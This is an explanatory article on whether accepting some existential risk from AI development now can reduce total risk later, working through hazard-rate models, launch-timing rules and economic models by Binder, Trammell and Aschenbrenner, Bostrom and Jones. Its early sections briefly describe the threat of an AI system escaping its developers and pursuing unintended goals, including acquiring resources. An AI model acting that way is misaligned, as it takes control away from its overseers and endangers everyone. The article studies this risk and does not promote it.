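# Accepting present risk from AI development to reduce later existential risk

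## What does it mean to accept risk now to lower it later?

Some researchers and AI companies argue that humanity should tolerate a limited existential risk at each stage of AI development, because what people learn at each step will make a final catastrophe less likely. Existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, so the proposal accepts some chance of such a disaster now to reduce the chance of one later. Critics answer that lessons from weak systems will not carry over to strong ones, that the decisive evidence will come too late, or that nobody has the right to take such a risk on everyone else's behalf.

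Extinction is the plainest case of existential catastrophe. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who wrote *The Precipice* (2020), described two others to the interviewer Andy Fitch: a collapse so deep that the survivors can never rebuild civilization, and a permanent global totalitarian regime. The central worry with AI is loss of control. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) defines catastrophe as an irreversible loss of human control over AI, caused by a system that is capable enough to escape its developers and pursues goals they did not intend.

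McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, gives several reasons to expect trouble by default, drawn largely from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). High intelligence does not bring good goals, a pointless goal is much easier to program than a valuable one such as human flourishing, and almost any goal gives a system a reason to acquire resources. For the probability of disaster, McAleese cites two expert surveys, with answers of 5% and 18%, and Ord's estimate of 10% for this century, which already assumes serious efforts at prevention. These figures are judgments, since there are no past cases to count.

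An AI agent that breaks into a company's servers does real damage, but people can investigate and repair the fault. Ord told Fitch that societies learn well from such errors, and that visible failure also builds the will to change things, whereas an existential catastrophe leaves nobody to do better next time. The present risk being accepted in exchange for lower risk later is therefore the part of today's danger that could be unrecoverable. Ordinary accidents are also harms, but they should be counted separately.

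### Adding up danger over time

The hazard rate measures a lasting danger as the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard over a period sums to H, the probability of catastrophe in that period is 1 − e^(−H). In Gan's illustration, a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year sums to 0.12, so the chance of catastrophe within the year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%. This is slightly below 12% because the catastrophe can happen only once, and each month's hazard counts only if no catastrophe has happened earlier. The cumulative risk is this probability over a whole path of development.

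Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, represent the same quantity by plotting hazard against time, with H as the area under the curve. They call this area cumulative risk, and when it is small, it nearly equals the probability of catastrophe. If the hazard never falls toward zero, the area grows without limit and catastrophe eventually becomes certain, even if the annual hazard is low. A steady hazard of 0.1% a year adds up to a risk of just under 10% over a century and 63% over a thousand years.

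A state risk accrues for as long as the world stays in a dangerous condition. For example, an asteroid strike is more likely by 2030 than by 2029 because there is one more year in which it could happen. A step risk comes from the move into a new condition, and its size does not generally depend on how long the move takes. A state risk therefore always gives some reason to leave the dangerous condition quickly, while a step risk creates no general presumption for or against delay. According to the EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*, Bostrom appears to have originated the distinction in *Superintelligence*, though some mentions of it predate the book. Ord also uses it in *The Precipice*, where he calls step risk "transition risk".

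McAleese treats the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best human minds in practically every field, as a single spike of step risk, after which either the catastrophe has happened or a well-behaved superintelligence can remove the other dangers. Gan's model includes both kinds of risk. Training a stronger system whose properties nobody yet knows carries step hazard, and operating an existing system carries state hazard every month. Gan's model suits the present question better, because if today's systems carried no state risk, people could study them in use for as long as they liked without adding existential risk. In Gan's model, slowing down by itself increases the total hazard, because the same gain in capability takes more months and state hazard builds up while step hazard stays the same. Delay helps only if people use the extra months to make systems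 safer.

Background risk is the risk from everything other than AI, and it continues while AI development is delayed. The natural part is small. McAleese cites Ord's estimate of about 1 in 10,000 per century for asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural hazards combined. The human-caused part, which includes nuclear war and engineered pandemics, is larger and much harder to estimate. It also includes step risks, since synthetic biology and other technologies will keep developing whether or not AI does.

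### An invented example in two stages

Suppose a developer has a moderately capable AI system and intends to build a far stronger one. It could build the successor at once. It could release the present system, spend a year studying how it fails in ordinary use, and then build the successor. Or it could spend that year studying the system only in a closed laboratory. The numbers that follow are invented to show how the arithmetic works.

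| Path | Risk at the present stage | Risk at the next stage, if humanity reaches it | Risk in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rushing | 1% | 30% | 30.7% |
| Study in use | 3% | 15% | 17.6% |
| Study without use | 0.5% | 22% | 22.4% |

Humanity has to survive both stages, so the chances of survival multiply. For study in use, the result is 0.97 × 0.85 = 0.8245, which leaves a total risk of 17.6%. This path has the lowest total risk, even though its present risk is three times that of rushing and six times that of laboratory study.

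How much present risk is worth accepting to study AI in use depends on the alternative. Rushing gives a survival chance of 0.693, and laboratory study gives 0.776. With a present risk of p, study in use gives (1 − p) × 0.85, which is better than rushing if p is below about 18.5%, but better than laboratory study only if p is below about 8.7%. A developer who compared study in use only with rushing could therefore defend a present risk of 15%. The total risk would then be about 28%, which is lower than the 31% from rushing but clearly higher than the 22% from laboratory study. Much of the dispute about AI is over which alternative is really available. People who think the only other choice is a reckless race will accept far more present risk than people who think careful study behind closed doors is possible.

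The example can also show how state risk reduces the benefit of accepting risk now. Suppose the 3% is the risk from one year of use at a steady hazard, and further years of use teach nothing new. After about three years, study in use is no better than a single year in the laboratory, and after nearly seven, it is no better than having rushed. Background risk also reduces the benefit, but the year of study would have to add about 16% background risk to cancel the gain over rushing.

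The 15% is the least reliable number in the table. An estimate of present risk can draw on a system that exists, but the later figure depends on how well lessons from that system apply to a stronger one that nobody has built. With the present risk fixed at 3%, study in use beats laboratory study only if it brings the later risk below about 20%. The assumed 15% is low enough, but the ranking would reverse if the later risk turned out to be only about five percentage points higher.

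These percentages depend on how people build and govern AI systems. Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, objects for this reason in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* to picturing AI as a throw of dice with a set probability of disaster. The three paths differ in risk only because people build and govern the systems differently. A path's present risk can therefore be lowered, and a developer who accepts 3% should still explain why it could not have been 2%.

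### What the risk is supposed to buy

The case for accepting present risk rests on four supposed gains, which have different defenders.

- Knowledge of how AI systems fail. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* gives this as a reason for what the company calls iterative deployment, the practice of releasing systems in steps and learning from each one how to make the next one safe.
- An earlier end to background risk. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, who likens the choice to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, argues that superintelligence could remove or reduce many of the other threats to civilization.
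- A safer actor in the lead. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that declining to build the technology may simply place it in the hands of authoritarian powers, and that a careful company can push its competitors to compete on safety.
- Political support for restraint, that is, for deliberately slowing, capping or halting AI capability. Carlsmith, a researcher at Anthropic who writes in a personal capacity, expects that political will might change dramatically as AI starts to transform the world.

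Carlsmith only partly represents the last view. He says the prospect of greater political will is a reason not to dismiss restraint, but he does not say that anyone should run a risk to create that will. Even if danger may change minds, arguing that some danger is worth accepting for that reason requires evidence that alarm leads to lasting limits. One piece of such evidence is the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, in which AI workers asked the US government to help build the means of slowing development (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

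Each gain from accepting risk now has to be compared with a different alternative. Knowledge gained from using a system has to be compared with what laboratory work could have taught at lower risk. Ending background risk sooner justifies the danger of haste only if the background risk is high enough. The argument for keeping a safer developer in the lead assumes that a rival will continue regardless, and it is much weaker if the rival would also have stopped. Any gain in political support has to be compared with a world in which people act on warnings, test results and argument before anything goes badly wrong. The gains can also conflict, because a company that speeds up to stay ahead of a rival has less time to learn from the system it has just released.

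### Risk for safety and risk for other benefits

All four gains are supposed to lower the total chance of catastrophe, even counting the danger accepted to get them. People also accept danger for other benefits, such as profit, economic growth, or getting a useful product a few months sooner. In those cases the total chance of catastrophe goes up, and they argue that the benefit is worth it.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) studies a trade of this second kind, in which AI makes consumption grow faster and may also raise the rate of extinction risk. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people grow richer. When it loses value fast enough (a risk-aversion parameter above one), a planner will tolerate very little extinction risk, however large the boost to growth. When the parameter is around one or below, whether to accept the trade becomes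 a serious question. The planner would be accepting risk for the sake of higher consumption, with no improvement in the odds of survival. Some of the benefit in Bostrom's paper is also of this kind, since he counts the longer and healthier lives that superintelligence could give to people now alive.

In practice, commercial and safety reasons for accepting risk occur together. A public release brings in revenue and also produces information about failures, so the company weighing these reasons has a financial interest in the answer. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slower pace. Amodei himself says commercial incentives can make the risks more acute. A mixed motive is a good reason to check each part of the safety argument, though it does not make the argument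 false.

One check is to ask whether the developer would run the risk even without the safety gain. Another is to examine each part of the risk separately. Suppose, in the invented example, that two percentage points of the 3% present risk from study in use come from features added to attract customers, which teach nothing about safety. Without those features the present risk would be 1%, the later risk would still be 15%, and the total would fall from 17.6% to just under 16%. The path as a whole would still be justified on safety grounds, since it beats both alternatives, but those two points would not be. The developer would have to defend them on commercial grounds to the people who bear the risk.

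## When can moving ahead lower total existential risk?

Other existential risks continue while AI is held back, so a pause meant to lower total existential risk could raise it instead. The effect depends on how quickly AI becomes safer during the pause and how dangerous the world is without AI.

One way to judge a delay is by how it changes the chance that humanity survives every existential danger, with no credit for benefits that come sooner. Bostrom (2003) gives the utilitarian case for this standard in *Astronomical Waste*. He estimates that the stars of the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, could support so many people that each second's delay in settling them loses the potential for at least ten trillion lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of decades loses a minute share of what the future could hold, while extinction loses all of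 it. Bostrom concludes that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. The argument works only for someone who adds up welfare across people and gives later lives nearly full weight. Someone concerned only with people already alive would have more reason to hurry.

Bostrom's figure of ten million years counts only the time lost to delay, but the background risk during the delay matters far more. If that risk is 0.1% a year, a gain of one percentage point in the chance of survival justifies about ten years of delay, a millionth of his figure.

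### A rule for when to stop waiting

In his 2026 paper on timing, Bostrom credits Binder (2021) with a minimal model of this trade. Let m be the background hazard per year, and let P be the launch risk, the chance that launching superintelligence now would end in catastrophe. Safety work reduces P at a proportional rate s, so a launch risk of P₀ today becomes P₀e^(−st) after t years. A launch that goes well ends background risk for good. To get there after a delay of t years, humanity has to survive the delay, with probability e^(−mt), and then the launch, with probability 1 − P. Its chance of long-run survival is therefore

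e^(−mt)(1 − P).

Each year of waiting cuts the launch risk, P, by sP. It also adds m(1 − P) to the total risk, because background risk does extra harm only in cases where the launch would have succeeded. Waiting lowers total risk while sP exceeds m(1 − P), so the best time to launch is when P has fallen to m/(m + s). The table applies this rule to a launch risk that starts at 20%.

| Background hazard (m) | Rate of safety progress (s) | Best delay | Launch risk by then | Total risk, including the wait |
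|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year | 10% a year | about 30 years | 1.0% | 3.9% |
| 0.1% a year | 50% a year | about 9 years | 0.2% | 1.1% |
| 1% a year | 10% a year | about 8 years | 9.1% | 16.0% |

The best delays in the second and third cases are similar, but for very different reasons. In the second, safety work goes so well that little launch risk remains after nine years. In the third, the world is so dangerous without superintelligence that humanity does best to accept a 9% chance of disaster at launch.

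The starting risk affects how long to wait, but not the risk level at which waiting should stop. Starting from 40% instead of 20% would add about seven years to the first delay. Launching immediately is best only when safety progress is very slow. With a starting risk of 20%, any s above four times m justifies some delay. That threshold is 0.4% a year in the first two cases and 4% in the third.

Most of the benefit of waiting comes early. In the first case, launching after five years instead of thirty gives a total risk of 12.6%, and launching after ten gives 8.3%. Waiting forty years gives 4.3%, barely above the minimum. A society that followed this rule would not need to know the right date exactly, but it would face much more risk if it skipped the first decade of waiting.

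The model assumes that researchers can keep making progress on safety while nobody launches, so launch risk falls over time. If they can learn what they need only by building stronger systems, s falls during a pause and the case for waiting weakens.

### How much safety a year of delay has to buy

The product sP is the yearly fall in AI risk, in percentage points. Carlsmith estimates that a fall of somewhere between 0.1 and 1 point a year is enough to justify further delay, even if safe superintelligence would remove all other dangers. The lower figure matches his estimate of non-AI existential risk, 0.1% a year, which he rounds up from Ord's figure of about 6% a century. The upper part of the range reflects the interests of people now alive, who die at a rate of about 0.75% a year. The lower end is therefore the relevant one for long-run survival. Binder's rule gives a slightly lower threshold,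 0.08 points a year when the launch risk is 20%.

Carlsmith thinks safety research could easily meet this threshold for years, though maybe not for decades. McAleese guessed in 2022 that a year of alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, would lower AI risk from 50% to about 49%. That one-point drop is ten times the reduction needed under Carlsmith's lower figure. Both numbers are guesses about research that nobody has done yet, but a tenfold margin leaves room for a large error.

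The background figure is also uncertain. McAleese cites Ord's estimates of about 1 in 1,000 per century each for nuclear war and climate change, or roughly 0.001% a year each, which is too small to justify hurrying. Most of Ord's 6% must come from other risks, so McAleese finds the strongest argument for speed in new technologies such as synthetic biology, which could one day give almost anyone the means of mass destruction.

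Some people think the world without AI is much more dangerous than this. The forum post *muddling along is more likely than dystopia* quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who saw a more than 50% chance that, without AI, "we end up dead or careening towards Venezuela" within a century. If all of that counted as existential risk, the hazard would be about 0.7% a year, and the best delay in the first case would fall from 30 years to about 11. But a country like Venezuela can recover, so only part of Alexander's figure should count. The post gives the example of nuclear regulation, which probably slowed American growth for 45 years without anything like a catastrophe.

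Carlsmith also warns advocates of restraint against setting the bar for resuming too high. He says some of them would delay over an AI risk of 1% or less without asking how fast that risk is falling, or would wait for a formal proof of safety or an overwhelming consensus. If safety progress is 10% a year, a society that refuses to launch until the risk is down to 0.1% would wait 53 years. Compared with following Binder's rule, this raises total risk from 3.9% to 5.3% if the annual background hazard is 0.1%, which is a modest increase. If the hazard is 1%, total risk rises from 16% to 41%, about twice the risk of launching on the first day.

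### If other dangers persist or grow

The rule assumes that safe AI ends background risk, and the argument for speed depends heavily on this assumption. If safe AI removes only a fraction f of that risk, the rest continues regardless of the launch date and doesn't affect which date is best, so fm replaces m in the rule. If safe AI halves background risk, the best delay rises from 30 years to 37 in the first case and from 8 to 14 in the third. If it doesn't reduce background risk at all, launching can't improve the chance of survival, however dangerous the world is.

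Carlsmith expects that superintelligence could eventually make civilization much more secure, but he would not be surprised if the first years after its launch were still dangerous. If this dangerous period would last the same number of years whatever the launch date, it lowers the chance of survival without changing the best date to launch. Delaying would be more valuable, though, if people could use the time to prepare for those years.

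Background risk may also rise during the delay. Bostrom expects existential risk from other technologies to increase, and near-term AI may be one of the causes. Carlsmith thinks the risk of a biological catastrophe could plausibly grow significantly as AI gives more people access to dangerous capabilities, perhaps faster than defenses improve. If this raised the background risk from 0.1% to 1% a year, the best delay in the first case would drop from 30 years to 8, and total risk would quadruple.

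That reply supports moving quickly only if the world already has the dangerous tools and can't get rid of them. Carlsmith instead concludes from it that a society planning to pause should do so earlier, before AI systems make biological weapons easier to build. AI short of superintelligence could also lower background risk during a slowdown, which would strengthen the case for waiting. Carlsmith's main doubt about a delay of several years is still that the world might become much more dangerous in the meantime, but he guesses that the easy early gains in alignment research would outweigh that danger.

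Even a sharp rise in background risk need not justify launching today. Suppose everyone knows that the hazard will jump from 0.1% to 1% in ten years. If launch risk starts at 20% and falls at 10% a year, the best plan is to launch just before the jump, because in this model a successful launch avoids all the later danger. If another technology will instead bring a one-off risk in year ten, society can launch just before it arrives or live through it and wait until year thirty. Launching first is better if the one-off risk exceeds about 4.5%. Anyone who wants AI sooner as a defense against synthetic biology therefore needs an estimate of how large that danger is and when it will arrive, and a reason to think the AI would be ready to help in time.

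### Counting risk by level of technology

In Binder's model, safety depends on the passage of time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider a world where technology itself brings safety, and their conclusion favors speed much more. In the abstract of the latest version of their paper, posted in December 2025, they write that the rate of technological growth that minimizes existential risk is typically positive and may easily be high. Below that rate, faster growth improves both prosperity and safety.

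The central step is a change in how to add up the hazard. In the simplest version of the model, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner set out in full in the 2024 version, the hazard δ depends only on the level of technology, A. Some inventions raise it, as nuclear weapons did, and others lower it, as vaccines do. Adding it up over technology levels instead of dates gives the same cumulative risk:

∫ δ(A) ÷ (dA/dt) dA.

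Each level's contribution to total risk is its hazard multiplied by the time the world spends there. Faster progress shortens that time without changing the hazard at any level.

In a hypothetical example, the world passes through three levels of technology, with hazards of 0.1%, 0.4% and 0.1% a year, before it reaches safety. The hazards sum to 12% if each level lasts 20 years and 6% if each lasts 10. People living through the faster path would see the annual hazard quadruple after 10 years instead of 20, and they might well conclude that progress was making the world less safe, even though the faster path halves the total risk.

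Within the simple model, a higher peak of danger gives more reason to cross it quickly, as long as the world has to cross it. A commenter on the forum post *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* suspected instead that the case for moving faster fails if the peak is high enough. Stopping short of the peak does not bring lasting safety, because the remaining hazard keeps adding up. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a setback that returns the world to 1924. The hazard might be lower at first, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and other dangers of the past century again.

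If no level of technology is ever safe enough, catastrophe is certain at any speed, so acceleration cannot make survival less likely. If safety does lie ahead, acceleration brings it closer. This reasoning depends on all technology speeding up together, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which it fails. In it, the hazard equals the level of technology multiplied by a factor that falls over time as (1 + t)^(−2) as safety improves, regardless of what happens to technology. If technology grows as (1 + t)^k with k below one, the total hazard over time is finite and humanity may survive. If acceleration raises k above one, the total is infinite and catastrophe is certain.

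A race in AI could resemble this second case, with capability advancing quickly while laws and safety research improve at their usual pace. Slowing AI alone also differs from slowing technology in general. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that speeding up vaccines while discouraging the tools for engineering pathogens may do more good than changing the pace of everything. But slowing AI becomes more like slowing technology in general as AI takes over more of the research in other fields, because a delay to AI would then delay much of that research too.

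### Whether richer societies buy more safety

The simple model gives no reason to expect later technology to be safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner supply one by adding a planner who can give up some consumption to lower the hazard, for example by banning a dangerous production process or paying for pandemic detection. As people grow richer, an extra unit of consumption matters less to them and staying alive is worth more. The planner therefore gives up nothing at first, so the hazard rises with technology. Later, the planner gives up a growing share of consumption, and the hazard falls. They call this path an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the economic theory that pollution and similar harms rise and then fall as a country develops.

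In their main example, survival is possible only if the value of extra consumption declines fast enough, with a risk-aversion parameter above one. At or below one, the planner still spends on safety, but the hazard falls too slowly or settles at a positive level, so catastrophe is certain to happen eventually. When survival is possible, faster growth helps because the world spends less time at each dangerous level and because the prospect of a richer future gives the planner a reason to protect it more carefully now.

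The benefit is modest in their own illustration. They start from a hazard of about 0.1% a year today, which begins to fall in about 25 years, and the chance of long-run survival comes to about 65%. A sudden ten-year leap in all technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. McAleese guesses that one year of alignment research would have a larger effect. If that guess is anywhere near right, an AI delay that produced such research would be worth more than a decade of faster general progress.

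Critics have mostly attacked the link between wealth and safety. According to a forum *Summary* of his argument, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that an earlier version of the model treated consumption as the source of danger, while the worst risks probably come from technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner respond that the newer model withstands this objection, and its hazard does depend directly on technology. A comment in the 2019 discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* raises a problem that the revision does not remove, which is that governments fearing conquest may pay for dangerous weapons and technology no matter how rich their citizens become.

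The planner in the model has no rivals and always strikes the best balance between consumption and safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that bad policy could reduce or reverse the benefit of acceleration, though they think the failure would have to be severe and lasting. They also say their result is not an argument against regulating dangerous technologies, since strict regulation in a richer future is one of the main ways growth makes the world safer in their model. A government that used the paper to justify both faster AI and weaker rules would be removing one of the model's main sources of safety.

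### When the danger comes from the step itself

The case for faster growth has so far concerned state risk. Step risk can behave differently. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the examples of a frontier virology laboratory and of building an AI whose effects are unknown but immediate. In their model, the yearly hazard is proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ. If ζ is one, doubling the speed doubles the yearly hazard and halves the number of years, so the total hazard stays the same. Gan's model treats step hazard this way. If ζ is two, doubling the speed quadruples the yearly hazard and halves the number of years, so the total hazard doubles.

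For AI, a value above one is plausible if developers train several new systems in such quick succession that they have no time to learn from the first before starting the next. A value below one would mean that taking several steps at once is safer than taking them one at a time.

Good policy can change this result too. Once the planner is already sacrificing consumption for safety, a brief acceleration lowers step risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), where β measures how strongly the hazard responds to safety sacrifices and γ is the risk-aversion parameter. With Trammell and Aschenbrenner's illustrative values, β = 2 and γ = 1.5, the threshold is 5. They caution that the formula is biased in favor of acceleration because it assumes that one safety measure can cover many experiments at once for the same cost. That is true of testing wastewater for new diseases, but not of protective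 equipment, since every laboratory needs its own. They offer the model as an illustration and conclude that the effect of acceleration on step risk is ambiguous.

The latest version combines state risk and step risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that step risk can make the safest growth rate finite, but that this rate stays above zero if there is any state risk. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, quotes the passage at length and takes it as proof that pausing only prolongs exposure to danger, and that caution should guide the direction of development but never slow it.

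An example shows why that does not follow. Suppose a stretch of progress at today's speed carries 1% summed state hazard and 4% step hazard, with ζ equal to two. At half speed, the state hazard doubles to 2% because the progress takes twice as long, and the step hazard falls to 2%, so the total drops from 5% to 4%. At a quarter of today's speed, the total is back to 5%. The safest speed is therefore positive, as the paper says, but it is half the present speed. If the two starting figures were swapped, it would be twice the present speed. Knowing whether AI development should speed up or slow down therefore requires estimating how much of its danger comes from operating existing systems and how much from building the next ones too quickly.

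## Whose interests decide how much risk is acceptable?

Binder's rule counts only the survival of humanity. People now alive also have an interest in living longer, because nearly all of them will die within a century even if humanity survives. If superintelligence could cure aging, each year of delay would deprive some of them of a much longer life. Someone who counts only the living may therefore accept far more risk than someone who also counts later generations.

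### Counting only people now alive

In his 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence, Bostrom adopts a person-affecting view, which counts only what happens to people who already exist. He deliberately leaves future generations for later work. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, which is roughly world life expectancy minus the median age. He also assumes that a successful superintelligence would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. The average person would then live another 1,400 years.

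Let x be the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone immediately. Launching now gives an average of (1 − x) × 1,400 years of life, and never launching gives 40, so launching raises life expectancy if x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. The threshold would drop to 33% if success added only 20 years to the 40.

Bostrom compares the choice to heart surgery. Without an operation, a patient with severe heart disease can expect to live a few more months, with a small but growing chance of death each day. The patient might die during the operation, but if it succeeds, they gain many years of better health. He prefers this comparison to Russian roulette because people who decline to play are safe, whereas about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence.

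The comparison fits each living person better than it fits humanity. An average person in this model has a 2.5% chance of dying each year, while Carlsmith puts humanity's own background risk at about 0.1%. In Bostrom's timing formula, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + s), where m₀ and m₁ are a person's yearly chance of death before and after a successful launch and s is the rate of safety progress. If the launch risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, people who care only about their own lifespans should launch within a year, at a risk of about 19%. Binder's rule would have humanity wait 30 years, until the risk was 1%, only because it counts the chance of humanity dying during the wait instead of each person's.

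The 97% figure is a break-even point between launching at once and never launching, and Bostrom does not recommend accepting that much risk. He writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and his tentative practical advice includes a short pause late in development.

### How the answer changes with age, patience and caution

Many people care less about benefits the further away they are. At Bostrom's medium discount rate of 3% a year, 40 expected years are worth about 18 years today and 1,400 only about 33, so the go/no-go threshold drops from 97% to 44%. Discounting can also favor speed if life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer, because an impatient person has more reason to want it soon. If life would be twice as good, the threshold rises from 44% to 72%.

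Extra years may also be worth less to someone who already expects many. Few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. Bostrom represents this caution with a parameter of 0.26, which he takes from research in health economics. Without discounting, this value lowers the threshold only to 93%. But someone with this parameter would accept a 40% chance of immediate death to double their remaining years, which seems very bold. Someone who would accept at most a 13% chance of death for the same gain has a parameter of about 0.8 and a threshold of 51%.

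The best time to launch also depends on age. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. By Bostrom's formula, a person expected to live ten more years should want to launch within a month, while a person expected to live sixty more years should want to wait thirteen years, until the risk is 14%. The older person would have a 27% chance of living to see that later launch. People who are poor or ill have less to lose now and more to gain from success.

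Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst-off favors an earlier launch. This conclusion depends on who counts as worst-off. If a full life is about 70 years and further years add little, the worst-off are the young, who risk missing out on a full life, and the best launch date is much later. Bostrom rejects that view, citing a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that very old people value the time they have left, but it cannot show how much anyone would value a thousandth year of life.

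The argument from priority also depends on the worst-off sharing in the benefits. Suppose only one person in ten gets the 1,400 years and everyone else still gets 40. Average life expectancy after a successful launch is then 176 years and the threshold is still 77%, but nine people in ten would run that risk for no extra life.

Medicine could also improve without superintelligence. If it raised remaining life expectancy to 200 years, the best delay in the earlier example would grow from less than a year to about sixteen years, and the risk at launch would fall from 19% to 4%. Bostrom says even a confident forecast of such a breakthrough could justify waiting decades, since most people could expect to live through the delay. He does not estimate how likely the breakthrough is, although it could change his answer more than most of the factors he models.

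### Higher incomes and longer lives

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Jones (2023) asks how much extinction risk people should accept for faster economic growth. In his simplest model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year and brings a 1% risk of extinction each year that people run it. The 1% figure is invented. Another year of AI reduces the expected value of life by 1% and adds 10% to consumption, so it is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times a year's consumption. The United States falls below that threshold, since the average American consumes about $40,000 a year and estimates put the value of a year of life at about $250,000, or six times as much.

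Growth eventually makes further risk not worth taking, because it raises the value of a year of life relative to a year's consumption. If the hazard is 1% a year, the planner should stop when that ratio reaches ten. With a risk-aversion parameter of one, the ratio takes 40 years to rise from six to ten, by which time consumption is 55 times higher and the cumulative risk is 33%. With a parameter of two, it takes four and a half years, consumption is 57% higher and the cumulative risk is 4%. If the hazard is 2% a year, the limit falls to five. The average American's ratio is already six, so the planner should never start.

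Jones then considers a one-off extinction risk at the moment people adopt the AI. Without the AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table gives the highest risk worth taking for each of three benefits.

| Risk-aversion parameter | Growth of 10% a year | Unlimited consumption at once | Growth of 10% and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
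| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When the parameter is two or three, even unlimited wealth adds little to the acceptable risk, because consumption can improve a life only so much. Medical progress is not limited in this way. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and Jones points out that this gain is in the same units as extinction risk, since both change a person's chance of dying. For anyone this cautious, the case for accepting a large risk depends on the forecast that AI will greatly extend life, since a forecast of rapid growth alone would not justify it.

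Poorer people might reasonably accept risks that richer people refuse, but only if the growth from AI reaches them. With a risk-aversion parameter of two, a person who consumes half the American average values a year of life at only two and a half times a year's consumption. If running the AI carried a 2% risk of extinction each year, the average American should reject it outright, but this person would run it for more than five years and accept a total extinction risk of about 10%.

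People who would accept a 1% risk from AI for the sake of longer lives should still be willing to pay a great deal to reduce it, even if they care nothing for future generations. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts from the value of about $10 million that American policymakers place on an existing life. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's average output.

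### Would the same arithmetic justify killing?

In a footnote, Bostrom says that his risk figure can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies at launch. An online commenter on the paper based an objection on this. Suppose someone could kill 97% of people, chosen at random, and give the other 3% lives of 1,400 years. Everyone's life expectancy beforehand would be 42 years, the same as with a launch that had a 97% chance of killing everybody, and two years more than with no launch. The killing would therefore be acceptable under the go/no-go model. The commenter added that anyone who cares even slightly about the future should think the launch is worse than the killing, because the surviving 3% could have descendants.

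Bostrom replied that the model shows only when launching raises life expectancy, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He thought there could be moral reasons to treat killing people in a lottery differently from allowing technology to advance, even if the two had equally good outcomes by some measure. A lottery would also leave its winners and losers with extremely unequal lives.

These are good reasons to think the lottery is wrong in ways that a launch is not, but they do not show that the launch is right. The objection also applies to less extreme risks. With a starting risk of 50% and safety progress of 5% a year, the optimal launch date in the timing model is after about nine years, when the risk is still 32%. A company that knowingly launched at that risk would be doing more than allowing technology to advance.

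Jones makes the same assumption in his own model, where a 10% chance of extinction is no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. He acknowledges that many people see a difference between the two, and that accounting for it could lower the risk they should accept.

### Future generations and doubtful forecasts

Even a small concern for later generations can change the best launch date considerably. The reader who raised the objection about killing also ran the timing model for people who would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future people. In the example with a 50% starting risk, they could wait about 22 years instead of nine, which would lower the chance of extinction at launch from 32% to about 16%. This small sacrifice allows a much longer wait because life expectancy changes slowly around its maximum.

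Giving the future more weight can lower or raise the acceptable risk. When Jones gives it more weight in the case of unlimited consumption, with a parameter of two, the highest acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI does not affect mortality. If AI halves the death rate, it rises from about 30% to 91%, because all later generations would live longer too. But Jones is comparing adopting AI now with never adopting it. If people can wait for a safer system, later generations can still have the cures and would lose very little from the delay. Jones says it may be best to wait until the risk can go no lower.

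Some advocates of faster AI development doubt that anyone can forecast the distant future well enough to act on it. Delay would leave people alive today to die of diseases that AI might cure, while its effect on people thousands of years from now is highly uncertain. These advocates also object to counting every possible future person. If the future could hold 10²³ people, lowering extinction risk by one part in ten trillion would then count for more than all eight billion people now alive. They think policy should mainly serve people who exist or soon will.

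That is a fair objection to using enormous population estimates to settle every question, but a less convincing reason to ignore extinction. We can know that extinction would prevent all later generations without a detailed forecast of the next million years. The benefits of speed also depend on a forecast, since no one has yet cured aging and it is unproven that a superintelligence could. And extinction would kill the people whose interests these advocates put first. One of them acknowledges that the case for acceleration depends largely on the risk being low.

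People alive today also care about what happens after they die. In *Full speed ahead!*, a 2026 reply to Bostrom, Häggström says that he cares about future generations and that Bostrom's calculations leave this preference out. Bostrom does consider people's concern for their living relatives, but he expects it to have little overall effect because younger people who would hurry for their parents' sake balance grandparents who would wait for their grandchildren's sake. That reasoning doesn't cover a wish for humanity to continue, which nearly always favors more caution about extinction.

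### Who has agreed to the risk?

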